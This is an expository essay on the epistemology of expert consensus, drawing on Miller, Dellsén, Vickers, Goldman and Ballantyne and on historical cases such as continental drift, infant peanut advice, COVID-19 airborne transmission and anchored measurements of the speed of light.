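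Miller uses the ulcer case to argue against another philosopher, Aviezer Tucker, who thought that uncoerced agreement among a large and varied group was a good enough sign that the group was right. Tucker reasoned that different people's biases were unlikely to all favour the same conclusion, but in the ulcer case they all favoured rejecting the bacterial theory. A prominent scientist had apparently refuted the theory in 1954, physiologists thought the stomach was too acidic for bacteria, and drug companies had little interest in replacing a lifelong treatment with a short course of antibiotics.

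The last condition is social diversity. Miller imagines that every kind of study finds passive smoking harmless, but that tobacco companies helped fund them all. Although the evidence converges, the funding explains the agreement better than knowledge does. By contrast, researchers in many countries and with many different funders accept the consensus that smoking itself causes lung cancer, and in 1999 even the cigarette maker Philip Morris publicly acknowledged this consensus. Diversity also helps protect against biases that nobody has thought of, much as randomisation in a drug trial helps balance unknown differences between patients.

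An outsider can often look up who paid for the research and where the researchers work. Judging whether the evidence converges is much harder, which is awkward in a test meant for people who cannot assess the evidence. Miller asks only for apparent convergence, partly because experts themselves disagree about how to combine different kinds of study. But in 1970, ulcer specialists would probably have told a patient who asked that there was no serious evidence against the acid theory.

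### Can dissent strengthen the case?

Dellsén argued in *When Expert Disagreement Supports the Consensus* (2018) that disputes among climate scientists are a reason to trust them where they agree. Critics of climate science often cite these disputes, such as the one over whether global warming paused in the years after 1998. But if the scientists simply followed the crowd or some authority, they would presumably have agreed about the pause too. Their disputes suggest that they examine evidence critically and in different ways, which makes their agreement on human-caused warming more impressive.

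In Bayesian terms, the argument works if experts are more likely to disagree about related questions when their consensus is justified than when it is not. Suppose the probabilities are 80% and 40%. A listener who thought a consensus was 75% likely to be justified (odds of 3 to 1) should then raise that to about 86% (6 to 1) on learning that the experts disagree about related questions.

Dellsén limits the argument to disputes within the same area of expertise, so physicists' disagreements about the existence of God do not count. He also claims only that disputes support the view that the experts' evidence justifies the consensus, which is weaker than saying that the consensus is true. Even so, the argument fails if a field debates everything except one shared premise. Ulcer specialists could argue for years about which drug or operation best reduced stomach acid, but their disputes would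 not have been a sign that acid caused ulcers. Dellsén replies that an explanation is less simple if it supposes that experts conform on one question and think freely about the rest. That is true, but experts could plausibly conform on a premise that every student learns in the first year.

Dellsén makes the bolder claim in *Consensus versus Unanimity* that dissent about a theory itself can be a reason to believe it. He imagines a layperson who already knows that at least 51 of 100 experts accept a theory. The layperson thinks there is a 1% chance of groupthink, in which nearly all of the other 49 adopt the majority's view uncritically. Otherwise, each of the 49 judges independently, with a 90% chance of accepting the theory if it is true and a 10% chance if it is false. The theory then gets the most support when 95 of the 100 experts accept it. If all 100 accept it, the support is only about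 as strong as if 86 did.

This happens because independent experts with a 10% error rate rarely all agree. If the theory is true, all 49 will accept it only about 0.6% of the time. If groupthink has a 1% chance of occurring and leads to unanimity half the time, it will produce unanimity about 0.5% of the time, nearly as often as independent judgement does. A layperson who hears that all 100 agree therefore has to take groupthink seriously, and under groupthink the last 49 votes provide no evidence.

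The result depends heavily on how reliable the experts are. If each has a 99% chance of accepting a true theory, all 49 will accept it about 61% of the time, and five dissenters would be much more surprising than none. Dellsén acknowledges that his argument does not apply where experts are very unlikely to be wrong, as with the shape of the Earth.

It also matters whether groupthink tends to eliminate dissent. According to Miller, Solomon's historical examples of unjustified consensus were wide agreements with a few dissenters, much like the 95 out of 100 that Dellsén considers better evidence than unanimity. But in Dellsén's example, independent experts judging a true theory produce 95 acceptances about 32 times as often as they produce 100, so 95 is still better evidence unless conformists produce it more than about 32 times as often as they produce unanimity.

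The larger problem with that comparison is Dellsén's idealisation that independent experts have practically no chance of agreeing on a false theory, and that any such agreement is due to groupthink. But people who think for themselves can all be wrong if they have the same misleading evidence, and the presence of a few dissenters does nothing to rule this out. Some dissent is also unrelated to how the majority reached its view. Companies can pay for it, and some of the dissenters in Vickers's COVID-19 poll were probably objecting only to the words "beyond reasonable doubt".

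So a 97% consensus is not necessarily better evidence than a unanimous one. Dellsén argues more convincingly that a few dissenters do not make a question open, and that a broadcaster would mislead its audience if it gave 3% of its climate coverage to sceptics but gave none of its coverage of unanimously accepted theories to sceptics of those theories.

### Vickers's 95% test and the history of error

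Vickers wants a test that people can apply without looking at the scientific evidence. In his book *Identifying Future-Proof Science*, he argues that a claim will last as long as science does if at least 95% of the relevant scientific community would call it a scientific fact and that community is large, international and diverse. For example, he thinks scientists will never give up the claims that humans evolved from fish and that the Milky Way is a spiral galaxy. He maintains that no claim meeting these criteria has ever been overturned, despite enormous opportunity.

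One objection is that scientists have often agreed on things that turned out to be false. Skeptic's list includes the beliefs that the sun goes round the Earth and that bloodletting is an effective treatment. If earlier experts were as sure of these as today's experts are of their own views, today's agreement may not deserve much more confidence. Vickers's criteria exclude some false consensuses. In the early 20th century, many physicists accepted René Blondlot's claim to have discovered N-rays, a form of radiation that does not exist, but this consensus, which Dellsén describes as one among French physicists, was not international.

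Newtonian mechanics is a harder case. Physicists in 1890 would surely have called it fact, but it is strictly false, since it breaks down near the speed of light. Miller counts it as partially true because it still describes bridges and satellites accurately. Vickers could agree and apply his test to the part that survived. But physicists in 1890 did not know which part that would be, and readers today do not know which parts of current theories will survive.

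Vickers could also reply that the physicists of 1890 were not a diverse community. That would protect his claim but leave a much shorter record to support it. By Miller's standard of diversity, which includes women and ethnic minorities, hardly any scientific community qualified before the later 20th century. The record without failures would then cover only several decades, and some mistakes from that period may not have come to light. Nobody polled earlier scientists, so historians have to guess whether 95% of them would have called a claim a fact, and they may be tempted to guess that they would not have if the claim later failed.

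The test is still a sensible way to identify very secure claims. It is hard to get 95% of a large and quarrelsome community to call something a fact, and a claim that reaches that level has usually withstood many attempts to refute it. A claim that falls short of it may well be true, since scientists avoid the word "fact" for things they consider only probable.

### Do these tests work for probabilities?

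Vickers's test can't be applied directly to most estimates of risk, because hardly anyone would call a 5% chance of catastrophe a scientific fact. Dellsén deliberately leaves probabilities out of his argument about unanimity. He says that scientists tend to tell the public whether they accept a theory, rather than how probable it is. But experts often do give the public probabilities for future dangers.

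Condorcet's theorem has a counterpart for numerical estimates. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the average approaches the true value as the number of estimates grows, if the estimates are independent, come from the same distribution and are unbiased (neither too high nor too low on average). The encyclopedia calls the last condition suspicious, and there is a particular reason to doubt it for small risks. An estimate of a 0.1% risk can be too low by at most 0.1 percentage points but too high by almost 100. If 99 experts correctly answer 0.1% and one answers 50%, the mean is about 0.6%, or about six times the true risk. The median is still correct, but it would not be if most of the experts had made the same mistake.

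Precise claims are also harder to get right than vague ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a climate panel that can easily recognise that temperatures will rise, but not that they will rise by exactly 2.3°C, because the evidence fits nearby values about as well. So agreement among experts that a danger exists is generally better evidence than agreement on its size.

The effective-number formula applies to estimates unchanged, and Miller's conditions need only slight adjustment. For a nuclear accident, a reader could ask whether the experts mean the same thing by "accident", whether the record of past accidents and a model of component failures give similar answers, and whether engineers who work for the plant's owner give much lower estimates than other engineers. For an unprecedented catastrophe there is no record of past cases, so a survey of experts may be collecting many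 people's reactions to the same few arguments.

Dellsén's suspicion of unanimity applies partly to risk estimates. If fifty experts all answered exactly 5%, they would probably be repeating a number they had heard somewhere, so some scatter is reassuring. If the answers are too scattered to be very useful, a survey could ask a less precise question, such as whether the chance of a given catastrophe this century is above 1%. If 95% of a large and diverse field said yes, that would be real agreement that a reader could use, even if the same people's exact estimates differed by a factor of fifty.

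## How do consensuses go wrong, and what is consensus drift?

Competent experts can agree on a wrong answer even if none of them is biased or wants to conform. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, showed how this can happen when people decide one after another. In an informational cascade, people sensibly set aside their own evidence after seeing what others chose before them.

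### How a cascade starts

Suppose doctors are deciding whether a new operation does more good than harm, and both answers are equally likely at the outset. Each doctor has private evidence, perhaps from a few patients, that points to the right answer 70% of the time. The doctors choose in turn, and each can see what earlier doctors chose but not their evidence.

Ann chooses first and follows her own evidence, since it is all she has. Bob can tell from Ann's choice what her evidence was. If his own evidence agrees with hers, he makes the same choice. If it doesn't, the two pieces cancel out and he tosses a coin.

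Now suppose Ann and Bob have both adopted the operation, but Carla's evidence is against it. Her evidence exactly cancels Ann's, leaving only Bob's choice to consider. Once Ann had adopted the operation, Bob had an 85% chance of adopting it if it was good (70% plus half of the other 30%) and a 65% chance if it was bad (30% plus half of the other 70%). Carla should therefore put the chance that the operation is good at 85 in 150, or about 57%, and adopt it too. She would have adopted it whatever her own evidence was, so the next doctor learns nothing from her choice. That doctor is in the same position as Carla and does the same, as does everyone afterwards. If Ann and Bob had made different choices, Carla would have been in Ann's position.

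The first two doctors both choose correctly 59.5% of the time and both choose wrongly 19.5% of the time. If they agree, every later doctor follows them in a cascade. If they differ, the next two doctors face the same odds. Each pair has a 79% chance of starting a cascade, so the profession ends up with the wrong answer about 25% of the time (19.5/79). After ten doctors, the chance that no cascade has begun is about 1 in 2,500.

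Ten thousand doctors who agree about the operation are therefore right 75% of the time, compared with 70% for Ann alone. If just 101 of them had voted in secret, each following their own evidence, the majority would have been wrong less than once in 10,000 votes.

The group does badly because a choice reveals so little. If the doctors could see one another's evidence, a long enough run of bad results would change everybody's mind. Bikhchandani and colleagues also mention a result that crowds generally converge on the right answer when people can choose from a continuous range of actions instead of two. This is a reason to ask experts for probabilities, since a toxicologist who puts a chemical's chance of causing harm at 62% reveals more than one who calls it dangerous. Scientists publish their data and argue about them, so they should be less prone to cascades than the doctors. But a busy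 specialist may know only what colleagues in the next subfield have concluded, and not the evidence behind it.

It helps if the best-informed person speaks last. If Ann spoke first and her evidence were known to be even slightly better than everyone else's, Bob would follow her at once, and the whole profession's view would rest on her evidence alone. For similar reasons, Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest that a doctor giving a second opinion should perhaps not hear the first.

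Their main medical example is tonsillectomy. Surgeons removed the tonsils of millions of children, mostly unnecessarily, without controlled studies to support the practice. In England in 1938, some regions had half the national rate and others had three times as much, and only differences in medical opinion seemed to explain this. A panel of Britain's Medical Research Council wrote that surgeons were operating "for no particular reason and with no particular result". Rates would vary locally if the first few doctors in each place set the pattern, but custom and the influence of senior surgeons could also produce this variation.

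Because a cascade rests on the evidence of so few people, a little public information can break it. If private evidence is right 75% of the time, a crowd of 1,000 ends up right about 81% of the time. With an average of ten public results along the way, each no more reliable than one person's evidence, that rises to 98%.

### Anchoring on earlier values

After a consensus forms, what a field believes, or is reported to believe, can also change in ways that new evidence does not explain. Such a change can be called "consensus drift", though this is not a settled technical term. Researchers' own estimates can drift, and so can panels' statements and the claims that other people repeat.

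In the 1930s and early 1940s, physicists agreed closely on a speed of light that was too low. Isaac (2022), in *Escape from Zanzibar*, gives these measurements:

| Year | Method | Speed of light (km/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 1935 | Rotating mirror | 299,774 ± 6 |
| 1937 | Electro-optical shutter | 299,771 ± 15 |
| 1940 | Electro-optical shutter | 299,771 ± 10 |
| 1941 | Electro-optical shutter | 299,776 ± 14 |
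| 1947 | Microwave resonator | 299,793 ± 9 |
| 1949 | Radar | 299,792.4 ± 2.4 |
| 1950 | Electro-optical shutter | 299,792.7 ± 0.25 |

In 1942 the physicist Raymond Birge, who compiled recommended values for physical constants, gave the speed of light as 299,776 ± 4 km/s, partly because different methods agreed. The accepted value today is 299,792.458 km/s, so his was about four standard deviations too low. Looking back in 1957, Birge noted that eight results from six investigators, using four methods, had agreed with one another twice as well as their stated errors implied. He thought that an experimenter whose result was far from the accepted value would look for faults in the apparatus until the result came close to that value, and then stop looking.

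Anchoring of this kind is hard for an outsider to detect because it makes methods that look independent agree. The 1930s measurements would apparently have met Miller's condition that several lines of evidence converge. In 2025 Holden Thorp, the editor of Science, proposed that policymakers speak of a "convergence of evidence" instead of a scientific consensus. Hawks replied in *Consilience, convergence, and consensus* that researchers in one field tend to choose their tests in the same ways because they have had the same advisers, funders and reviewers. He would rather see agreement between separate disciplines.

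The correction to the speed of light came largely from engineers, whose radar measurements had to match real distances on the ground, whatever value physicists expected. During the Second World War, British engineers who guided bombers by radar found that the official speed gave slightly wrong distances. Carl Aslakson, who was trying to improve radar surveying in the United States, had a similar problem. He checked the equipment and the calculations before concluding that the accepted speed was wrong, and then learned that the Army Map Service had independently reached nearly the same figure as his.

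Some physicists now guard against anchoring with blind analysis, in which somebody shifts the data by a secret amount. The experimenters must finish correcting for errors before they learn how close their result is to the expected answer. For a 2021 measurement at Fermilab of the magnetism of the muon, a particle like a heavy electron, an outsider altered the rate of the experiment's clock. The physicists learned the true rate only after they had compared their results and decided to publish.

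*Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff 2002, first published in 1986) examined how well physicists had judged their own errors. If the stated errors had been right, about 2% of new measurements would have been more than 2.3 standard deviations from the old ones. The actual share was about 10% to 40%, according to *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise* (Hammitt and Shlyakhter 1999). Some of these surprises have causes other than anchoring. Robert Millikan's 1912 value for the charge of the electron was wrong by three standard deviations because he had relied on a faulty figure for the viscosity of air.

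Climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, is a less clear case. In 1979 a panel led by the meteorologist Jule Charney put it at 1.5 to 4.5°C. According to RealClimate's *Climate sensitivity* (2006), Charney averaged one model's 2°C and another's 4°C to get 3°C, then widened the 2 to 4°C range by half a degree at each end. The IPCC repeated the panel's range in 1990, 1995 and 2001. It raised the lower end to 2°C in 2007 but returned to 1.5°C in 2013, so the original range was in use 34 years later. In 2021 the IPCC narrowed it to 2.5 to 4°C, after researchers combined evidence from physical processes, the warming since the 19th century and ancient climates.

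Lahn's *Boundary Objects* describes an influential 1998 study by Jeroen van der Sluijs and colleagues of the estimated range of climate sensitivity. Modellers first used climate sensitivity to compare their models with one another. After assessment reports used it to tell governments how much warming to expect, people began to treat it as a measurable property of the climate. The range was originally based on two models and a margin for error, but later IPCC reports gave the same numbers as a range with at least a 66% chance of containing the true value.

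The evidence also made the range hard to narrow. Knutti and Hegerl argued that the physics of the climate's response makes high values fundamentally difficult to rule out. The IPCC had a reason to lower the bottom of the range in 2013, because estimates from the historical record had been coming out lower than those from models and ancient climates. Charney's range has also held up, since the 2021 range lies entirely inside it. Still, a reader in 2001 should not have counted four reports with the same range as four separate findings.

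Anchoring also affects the people who read the reports. Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues warned in *The Limits of Consensus* (2007) that the IPCC's emphasis on consensus had anchored policymakers on the expected outcomes, when they also needed to understand extreme possibilities that a consensus may leave out.

### New members and new wording

A panel can change its position because its members have changed. In 2002 the US Preventive Services Task Force, which advises doctors, recommended regular mammograms for women from the age of 40. In 2009 it recommended against routine screening for women in their forties and left the decision to them and their doctors. Both times, its reviewers estimated that screening reduced breast cancer deaths in this age group by about 15%. New computer models of the benefits and harms explain some of the change. But the task force's membership had also turned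 over, and the new members seem to have given more weight to false alarms and unnecessary biopsies. In 2024 the task force went back to recommending screening from 40.

Changes in wording can have a similar effect. In 2007 the IPCC gave a best estimate for climate sensitivity of about 3°C. In 2013 it gave none, saying that the lines of evidence did not agree on a value, and in 2021 it gave 3°C again. When Pearce (2013) discussed the missing estimate on a University of Nottingham blog, a commenter replied that readers cannot tell from a range alone whether the values in it are evenly spread or skewed towards one end. The views of individual climate scientists probably changed much less abruptly than the summaries did.

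A panel's consensus can shift because its members change their minds or because its membership changes. Telling which happened requires asking the same people the same question twice, which panels seldom do. Shifts between rounds of the surveys of AI researchers are hard to interpret for the same reason.

### Claims that lose their qualifications

A claim can also come to seem more certain as people repeat it. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, traced one such claim about inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. The claim was that patients' muscles produce β amyloid, a protein that accumulates in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, and that this protein damages the muscles. Greenberg, a neurologist, found 242 papers that discussed the claim and mapped the 675 citations they used to support their statements.

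Four of the most authoritative papers reported experiments that supported the claim. All four came from the same laboratory, and two probably described mostly the same data. Another six papers had data that weakened or refuted the claim. Three of these covered 35 patients, of whom 28 had no affected muscle fibres and seven had five or fewer, in samples that typically contain thousands. Yet the four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to these ten papers. Two of the neglected papers came from the same laboratory as the supportive ones, so other scientists were not simply ignoring its rivals. Authors left out the unwelcome data without rebutting them.

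Some authors cited contrary evidence as if it supported the claim. One team had found none of the amyloid-related protein in three of five patients and only a few affected fibres in the other two, but three later papers cited this work as support. The laboratory had suggested that the deposits "may represent early changes" in the disease, but later authors cited that paper when stating as fact that the deposits came first. Nine of the 37 citations for this point were to papers that did not address the order of events.

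Review articles made the problem harder to notice. Four reviews by one research group lay on 95% of the citation chains supporting the claim. Greenberg also found biased citations or invented facts in eight of the nine successful US government research grant applications he obtained.

Greenberg studied how the belief spread and did not test whether it was true, and one example cannot show how common such distortions are. But counting papers can mislead as a measure of agreement, since a couple of hundred papers may repeat a claim that rests on one laboratory's work. Greenberg suspected an information cascade, though this one proved less fragile than the theory would suggest. Scientists rarely cite a negative result again after publishing it because they have little more to say about it, and grant applicants have an incentive to build on a popular hypothesis. A reader can sometimes catch the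 problem by tracing a claim back to the original experiment and checking whether later papers dropped a qualifier such as "may".

### Continental drift

In 1912 the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once formed a single landmass and since moved apart. The coastlines of Africa and South America fit together, fossils of the same species occur on both sides of the Atlantic, and ancient glaciers left traces in places that are now hot. Most American geologists and many European ones rejected the idea, and several leading geologists attacked it at a 1926 symposium in New York.

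This was a strong majority view in the United States but weaker elsewhere. Arthur Holmes, a British geologist, suggested around 1930 that slow currents in the Earth's mantle could carry continents. In South Africa, Alexander du Toit collected further evidence for drift from the rocks of the southern continents. Nobody polled geologists at the time, so the size of the majority is unknown.

The sceptics had some good arguments. Wegener had no plausible mechanism, and the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys calculated that the forces Wegener proposed were far too weak to move continents. Wegener also believed Greenland was moving away from Europe by metres a year, hundreds of times the real rate. In *The Rejection of Continental Drift* (1999), Oreskes argued that many American geologists also disliked his method. They believed a scientist should weigh several hypotheses against the facts, and Wegener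 seemed to be an advocate for one. He did have evidence from several disciplines, as Hawks recommends, but specialists could explain away each piece separately, for instance by supposing that animals had crossed on land bridges that later sank.

New kinds of data changed geologists' minds. In the 1950s, physicists who studied the magnetism of old rocks found signs that Europe and North America had moved relative to each other. In 1963 Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews explained magnetic stripes on the ocean floor by proposing that new floor forms at mid-ocean ridges and spreads outwards. Surveys in the next few years found matching stripes on either side of a ridge, and by the end of the decade most geologists accepted that continents move. This correction came more than fifty years after Wegener's proposal, but only about five years after Vine and Matthews explained the stripes.

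### Peanuts for infants

The advice to keep peanuts from infants had much less evidence behind it. In 1998 the British government advised families with a history of allergies not to give children peanuts before age three, and the American Academy of Pediatrics gave similar advice for high-risk infants in 2000. Experts reasoned that early exposure might cause an allergy, which was plausible, but no trial had tested whether avoiding peanuts in infancy prevented one. The agreement was among official committees in a few countries, and avoidance was far from universal. Many Israeli parents were giving their babies a peanut snack.

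In 2008 a team led by the London allergist Gideon Lack reported that 1.85% of Jewish schoolchildren in Britain had a peanut allergy, compared with 0.17% in Israel. The American academy withdrew its advice the same year for lack of evidence, and Britain did so in 2009. Neither yet told parents to do the opposite, because the two groups of children might have differed in other ways.

Lack's team then ran a trial, published in 2015, that randomly assigned 640 infants aged 4 to 11 months to eat peanut products regularly or avoid them. All the infants had severe eczema, an egg allergy or both. At the age of five, 17.2% of the children who had avoided peanuts were allergic to them, compared with 3.2% of those who had eaten them. The difference was large both among children with no reaction to peanut in an initial skin test (13.7% against 1.9%) and among those with a mild reaction (35.3% against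 10.6%). The team had excluded infants with strong reactions, so the trial does not show whether eating peanuts early would be safe for them.

For many high-risk children, then, avoiding peanuts had increased the danger it was meant to reduce. In 2017, American guidelines recommended introducing peanuts early to such infants. The trial's results came 15 years after the academy's advice, although researchers could have started the trial in 2000 because it needed no new technology.

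### Airborne transmission of COVID-19

On 28 March 2020, the World Health Organization (WHO) wrote on Twitter: "FACT: #COVID19 is NOT airborne." It believed that the virus spread mainly through touch and through droplets that soon fall to the ground. The tweet left out an exception that the WHO's scientific guidance made for certain hospital procedures.

The WHO cited an analysis of 75,465 cases in China that had not reported any airborne transmission. This was weak evidence, since investigators who expect infection through close contact may not look for other routes. The WHO also relied on a rule in infection control that particles larger than 5 micrometres fall quickly. Katherine Randall, Linsey Marr and colleagues later found that this rule misused a number that originally described something else. Particles smaller than about 5 micrometres can reach deep into the lungs, where tuberculosis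 takes hold, but much larger ones can also float in the air long enough for people to inhale them.

Many infection-control specialists shared the WHO's view, but many scientists who study airborne particles did not. A group led by the physicist Lidia Morawska contacted the WHO in early April 2020, and in July, 239 scientists backed a published appeal by Morawska and Donald Milton. They could point to outbreaks such as the one at a choir practice in Washington state on 10 March, where an infected member sang with 60 other people and up to 52 of them later fell ill. Droplets and touch alone do not easily explain so many infections.

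Days after the appeal, the WHO said it could not rule out airborne transmission in crowded and poorly ventilated rooms. In April 2021 it told the public that people could catch the virus by inhaling it in such places, and in December it began to use the word "airborne" in its public advice. The WHO had taken 13 months to correct the substance of its advice and 21 months to adopt the term. In the meantime, official advice put too much emphasis on cleaning surfaces and too little on fresh air.

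### How often do consensuses fail?

People remember these cases because the experts were wrong, so we cannot use them to estimate how often a consensus is wrong. Few historians write about a consensus that formed in 1950 and is still correct.

A fair count of failed consensuses would need a list of claims chosen by someone who didn't know how they turned out, such as a random sample of statements that textbooks and official panels presented as agreed in 1980. Researchers would use documents from the time to record how strong and widespread the agreement was. They would also decide in advance what counts as a failure, because errors vary in size. Geologists who thought that continents stay put were simply wrong, while the physicists of 1941 had the speed of light wrong by about 0.006%. Each claim would also need to have faced a serious test since 1980, or beliefs that nobody had re-examined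 would count as successes.

The definition of consensus must not depend on the outcome either. *Scientific Consensus* (2008), a blog essay for laypeople, lists sensible warning signs, including little evidence, a politically charged atmosphere and domination by industry. But it then denies that agreement with these features is genuine scientific consensus. On that definition, the peanut advice would not count as a failed consensus, and the failure rate would be low partly because the definition excludes such cases.

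Medicine has something closer to a fair count of how often established practices fail when tested. Vinay Prasad and colleagues reviewed ten years of New England Journal of Medicine articles for *A Decade of Reversal* (2013) and found 363 that tested an established practice. Of these, 146 (40%) found the practice no better than its predecessor or a simpler alternative, 138 (38%) supported it, and the rest were inconclusive. This doesn't mean that 40% of medical practice is mistaken, because researchers tend to test practices that somebody already doubts. Doctors may also have adopted some of these practices without reaching a consensus.

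Even if laypeople knew accurately how often expert consensus fails, they would also need to know how often the people who disagreed with the experts were right before deciding whether to ignore the experts. Wegener is famous because he was right, but a fair count would include all the other outsiders whose theories geologists rejected, most of which were presumably wrong.

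## Who counts as an expert on a given risk?

Anyone who counts experts has to decide whom to include. Wegener was a meteorologist, and many of the geologists who rejected continental drift would not have counted him as an expert. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, defined an expert as someone who has many true beliefs about a subject, far more than most people have, and can work out answers to new questions about it. Under this definition, knowing slightly more than others is not enough if everyone is mostly wrong. The definition is reasonable, but a layperson can't apply it directly without knowing which beliefs are true. Laypeople can see who has a reputation for expertise, but some people with that reputation lack the knowledge.

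### How a novice can choose between rival experts

Goldman considers a novice who hears two apparent experts contradict each other and has no opinion of their own worth relying on. Socrates raises the same problem in Plato's *Charmides* when he wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. Goldman discusses five kinds of evidence that might help the novice: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials, interests and track records.

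A layperson listening to two toxicologists debate a pesticide can't check most of what they say, but may notice that one answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered. Goldman thinks this gives the layperson some evidence that the first toxicologist knows more. The evidence is weak, because a quick and fluent speaker can seem better informed than a slow one, and lawyers coach their expert witnesses to speak that way. A careful scientist may also have no ready answer to an objection because it is too confused for anyone to have raised it before.

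Goldman uses Bayes's rule to prove that other experts' agreement with a claim adds no evidence for it if they would have been just as likely to agree had it been false, as a guru's disciples would. He thinks creationists depend more on their leaders' opinions than evolutionary biologists do, so he would not side with the creationists even if they outnumbered the biologists.

Coady replies in *When experts disagree* that followers' agreement can sometimes count as evidence, and that Goldman's proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. It plausibly counts, for example, when the followers have chosen their leader well. If forty doctors defer to one surgeon after watching her results for years, their deference is evidence that she is good, even though none of them has examined the patient.

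Credentials have a similar weakness. A degree or licence shows that established members of a field found its holder competent by their own standards, so it is weak evidence of expertise if the field is mistaken. In 1930, for example, an American doctorate in geology did not indicate that its holder was right about continental drift. Goldman cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that mental health professionals had plenty of credentials but doubtful expertise.

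Interests are often easier to find out about. Goldman describes a 1999 analysis of published studies of new cancer drugs. Of the studies with nonprofit sponsors, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug company sponsors. Bias may not explain the whole gap, since companies may prefer to pay for studies of drugs that already look promising. In many disputes both experts have something to gain, so knowing their interests doesn't help a novice choose between them. A bias that a whole field shares is even harder for an outsider to see.

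Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise. In 2001, hardly anyone could have said whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing there that day will know. Similarly, a car owner who can't diagnose an engine can see that it runs again after a mechanic works on it. If people with proven records train others or vouch for them, a novice has some reason to trust those others too.

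A juror cannot look up how often each expert witness has been right. For rare disasters, there may be no record to look up. If an engineer has correctly predicted a hundred small leaks, it is still unclear how well they can predict the collapse of a dam. The people with the best records on checkable forecasts may not be specialists in the danger being assessed.

### Questions that belong to several fields

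Linus Pauling won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and peace, then claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could prevent colds and treat cancer. *Epistemic Trespassing* (Ballantyne, 2019) uses Pauling as an example of an expert who passes judgement in a field where he lacks the relevant evidence or the skill to interpret it. Ballantyne argues that people who realise they are trespassing should become less confident, unless they have good reason to think their judgement is sound anyway.

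Pauling crossed an obvious boundary, but a specialist can also trespass without noticing, because some questions require evidence or skills from several fields. Ballantyne calls these "hybridized questions". Researchers need palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography, for example, to explain the mass extinction that ended the age of the dinosaurs.

Most forecasts of risk are of this kind. Suppose a government wants to know how many people a new respiratory virus will kill over two years in a country of 50 million. The basic calculation is simple:

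deaths = population × share infected × share of the infected who die

The numbers that go into it depend on matters that different people study:

| Part of the forecast | Who knows most about it |
|---|---|
| How easily the virus spreads and how it makes people ill | Virologists, epidemiologists and doctors |
| How much people will avoid one another, and for how long | Psychologists and sociologists |
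| How soon factories can make a vaccine and clinics can deliver it | Manufacturers and logistics specialists |
| Whether governments will close schools or pay for vaccines | Political scientists and officials |

Suppose a virus reaches a country of 50 million people. It will kill between 0.4% and 0.6% of those infected, and between 10% and 60% of the population will catch it, depending mostly on how people and governments react. The number of deaths could then be anywhere from 20,000 to 180,000. If medical researchers established that the fatality rate was exactly 0.5%, the range would still be 25,000 to 150,000. If they left the fatality rate uncertain but somebody knew that 40% of people would catch the virus, the range would shrink to 80,000 to 120,000. A journalist who wants a forecast will probably call a virologist, even though most of the uncertainty in this example is outside virology.

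The virologist could say that if 40% of people catch the virus, about 100,000 will die. Ballantyne counts conditional claims like this as part of an expert's own field. But the parts are not completely separate. More of the infected will die if hospitals run out of beds, and more people will stay at home if they hear that others are dying. Somebody still has to put the parts together, and none of the specialists in the table has been trained to do all of it.

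Trespassers could defend themselves by arguing that the other field has nothing relevant to offer, that their own evidence settles the matter, or that their skills carry over. Ballantyne expects the last argument to be especially common but thinks it usually fails. For example, researchers in Brazil found that children who could do calculations while selling corn and peanuts in the street could not solve similar problems on paper at school.

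People also apply skills to problems they don't fit. In another study, researchers told middle school students that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats, then asked how old the captain was. About three-quarters of the students gave a number. A physicist would make a more sophisticated version of the same mistake by fitting a familiar curve to the first month of an epidemic without asking why people might change their behaviour in the second.

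### Specialists, neighbours and anyone with a degree

How much scientists seem to agree can depend heavily on which ones a researcher asks. In 2009, Peter Doran and Maggie Kendall Zimmerman of the University of Illinois at Chicago published a survey of earth scientists. They had invited 10,257 people, mostly from American institutions, and 3,146 took part. One question was whether human activity is a significant contributing factor in changing average global temperatures. Agreement was much higher among specialists:

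| Group | Answered yes |
|---|---|
| Economic geologists | 47% (48 of 103) |
| Meteorologists | 64% (23 of 36) |
| All respondents | 82% |
| Climate scientists who published mainly on climate change | 97% (75 of 77) |

Some critics object that this 97% figure comes from only 77 of more than 3,000 respondents. The small number makes the figure imprecise, and the true share among such specialists could plausibly have been as low as 91%. But Doran and Zimmerman had good reason to look at these specialists separately, because the other respondents included palaeontologists and geochemists who may never have studied the causes of recent warming.

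It is less clear why agreement was higher among specialists. They presumably knew more about the evidence, but people who reject the idea of human-caused warming are also unlikely to spend a career publishing on it. Economic geologists study ores and fuels, so some of them may have had a stake in the answer.

A second survey ten years later suggests that knowledge was at least part of the explanation. *Consensus revisited* (Myers, Doran and colleagues, 2021) found that 98.7% of 153 confirmed climate experts attributed warming mostly to human activity, which is a stronger claim than calling it a significant factor. Agreement among meteorologists had risen from 64% to 91%, according to SciTechDaily. The earlier survey included so few meteorologists that their figure could easily have been wrong by 15 percentage points, but the rise was larger than that. *Expert Disagreement* (2017), a column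 by a risk communication consultant, describes this as a familiar pattern, in which specialists accept new evidence promptly and neighbouring fields take longer.

The Oregon Petition had much looser standards. Arthur Robinson, a biochemist, began circulating it in 1998. The signers urge the US government to reject the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty limiting greenhouse gas emissions, and declare that there is no convincing evidence that these gases will cause catastrophic heating. By 2016, the organisers claimed 31,487 signatures. Snopes' *Over 30,000 Scientists Declare Climate Change a Hoax?* points out that signers needed only a bachelor's degree in an appropriate scientific field. The total included 2,586 doctors and vets, and only 12% of the signers had a degree in earth, environmental or atmospheric science. KQED noted that, by the project's own count, just 40 had trained in climatology.

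The organisers also did little to verify the names. Critics added characters from *Star Wars* and "Dr." Geri Halliwell of the Spice Girls. In 2001, Scientific American sampled 30 signers who claimed a doctorate in climate science and was able to identify 26. Eleven still agreed with the petition, but only three of these had relevant expertise, including one active climate researcher. Six would no longer sign, three did not remember the petition, one had died and five did not reply.

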